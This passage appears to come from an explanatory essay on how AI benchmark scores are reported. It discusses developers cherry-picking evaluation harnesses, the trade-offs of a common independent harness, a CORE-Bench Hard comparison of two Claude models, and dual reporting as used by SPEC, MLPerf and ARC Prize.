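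Known weaknesses in the grading are harder to report, because describing one may show developers how to exploit it. Gipiškis and Kurasova's card still has a field for describing how a method could score well without really improving. Benchmark designers should probably fix a serious flaw first and then describe it.

A developer can also disclose the full setup behind a score and still mislead, by trying ten harnesses and publishing only the highest result. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not prevent this. Marie describes a milder form, in which a company tunes the setup for its new model and then compares the result with rivals' older scores. A record of earlier attempts would help, but outsiders can't easily check that it is complete.

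### What a common harness fixes and what it costs

If an independent tester runs every model in one public harness, developers can't choose a harness that raises their scores, and they have no secret harness to protect. Readers get one number per model that they can compare. The tester only has to describe the harness once, though somebody must pay to run every model in it. A shared harness doesn't stop gaming, and may make it easier, because developers can train their models to do well in a harness that never changes.

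It can also pick the wrong winner. Batzner and colleagues list scores from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard for two Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard:

| | Claude Code harness | CORE-Agent harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (older) | 42.2% | 51.1% |

A tester who used only CORE-Agent would have reported that the newer model was 9 points worse. With 45 tasks, that gap is only four tasks and could be chance. The tester would have missed the newer model's 36-point lead in Claude Code, which is much harder to dismiss as chance.

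Even a simple exam can need exceptions. In 2024 Stanford tested the major models on MMLU with standardized prompts and published every prompt and answer, but Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) says that Claude needed an exception. Harnesses also go out of date, because designers build them around the weaknesses of current models, which later models may not share.

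SPEC and MLPerf dealt with this by publishing both kinds of result, and ARC Prize now does the same for its puzzle games. For AI agents, that would mean a required score in a common harness and an optional one in the developer's own, each reported with its conditions. An independent tester should produce the required score, since a developer could still repeat the test and report only the best result.
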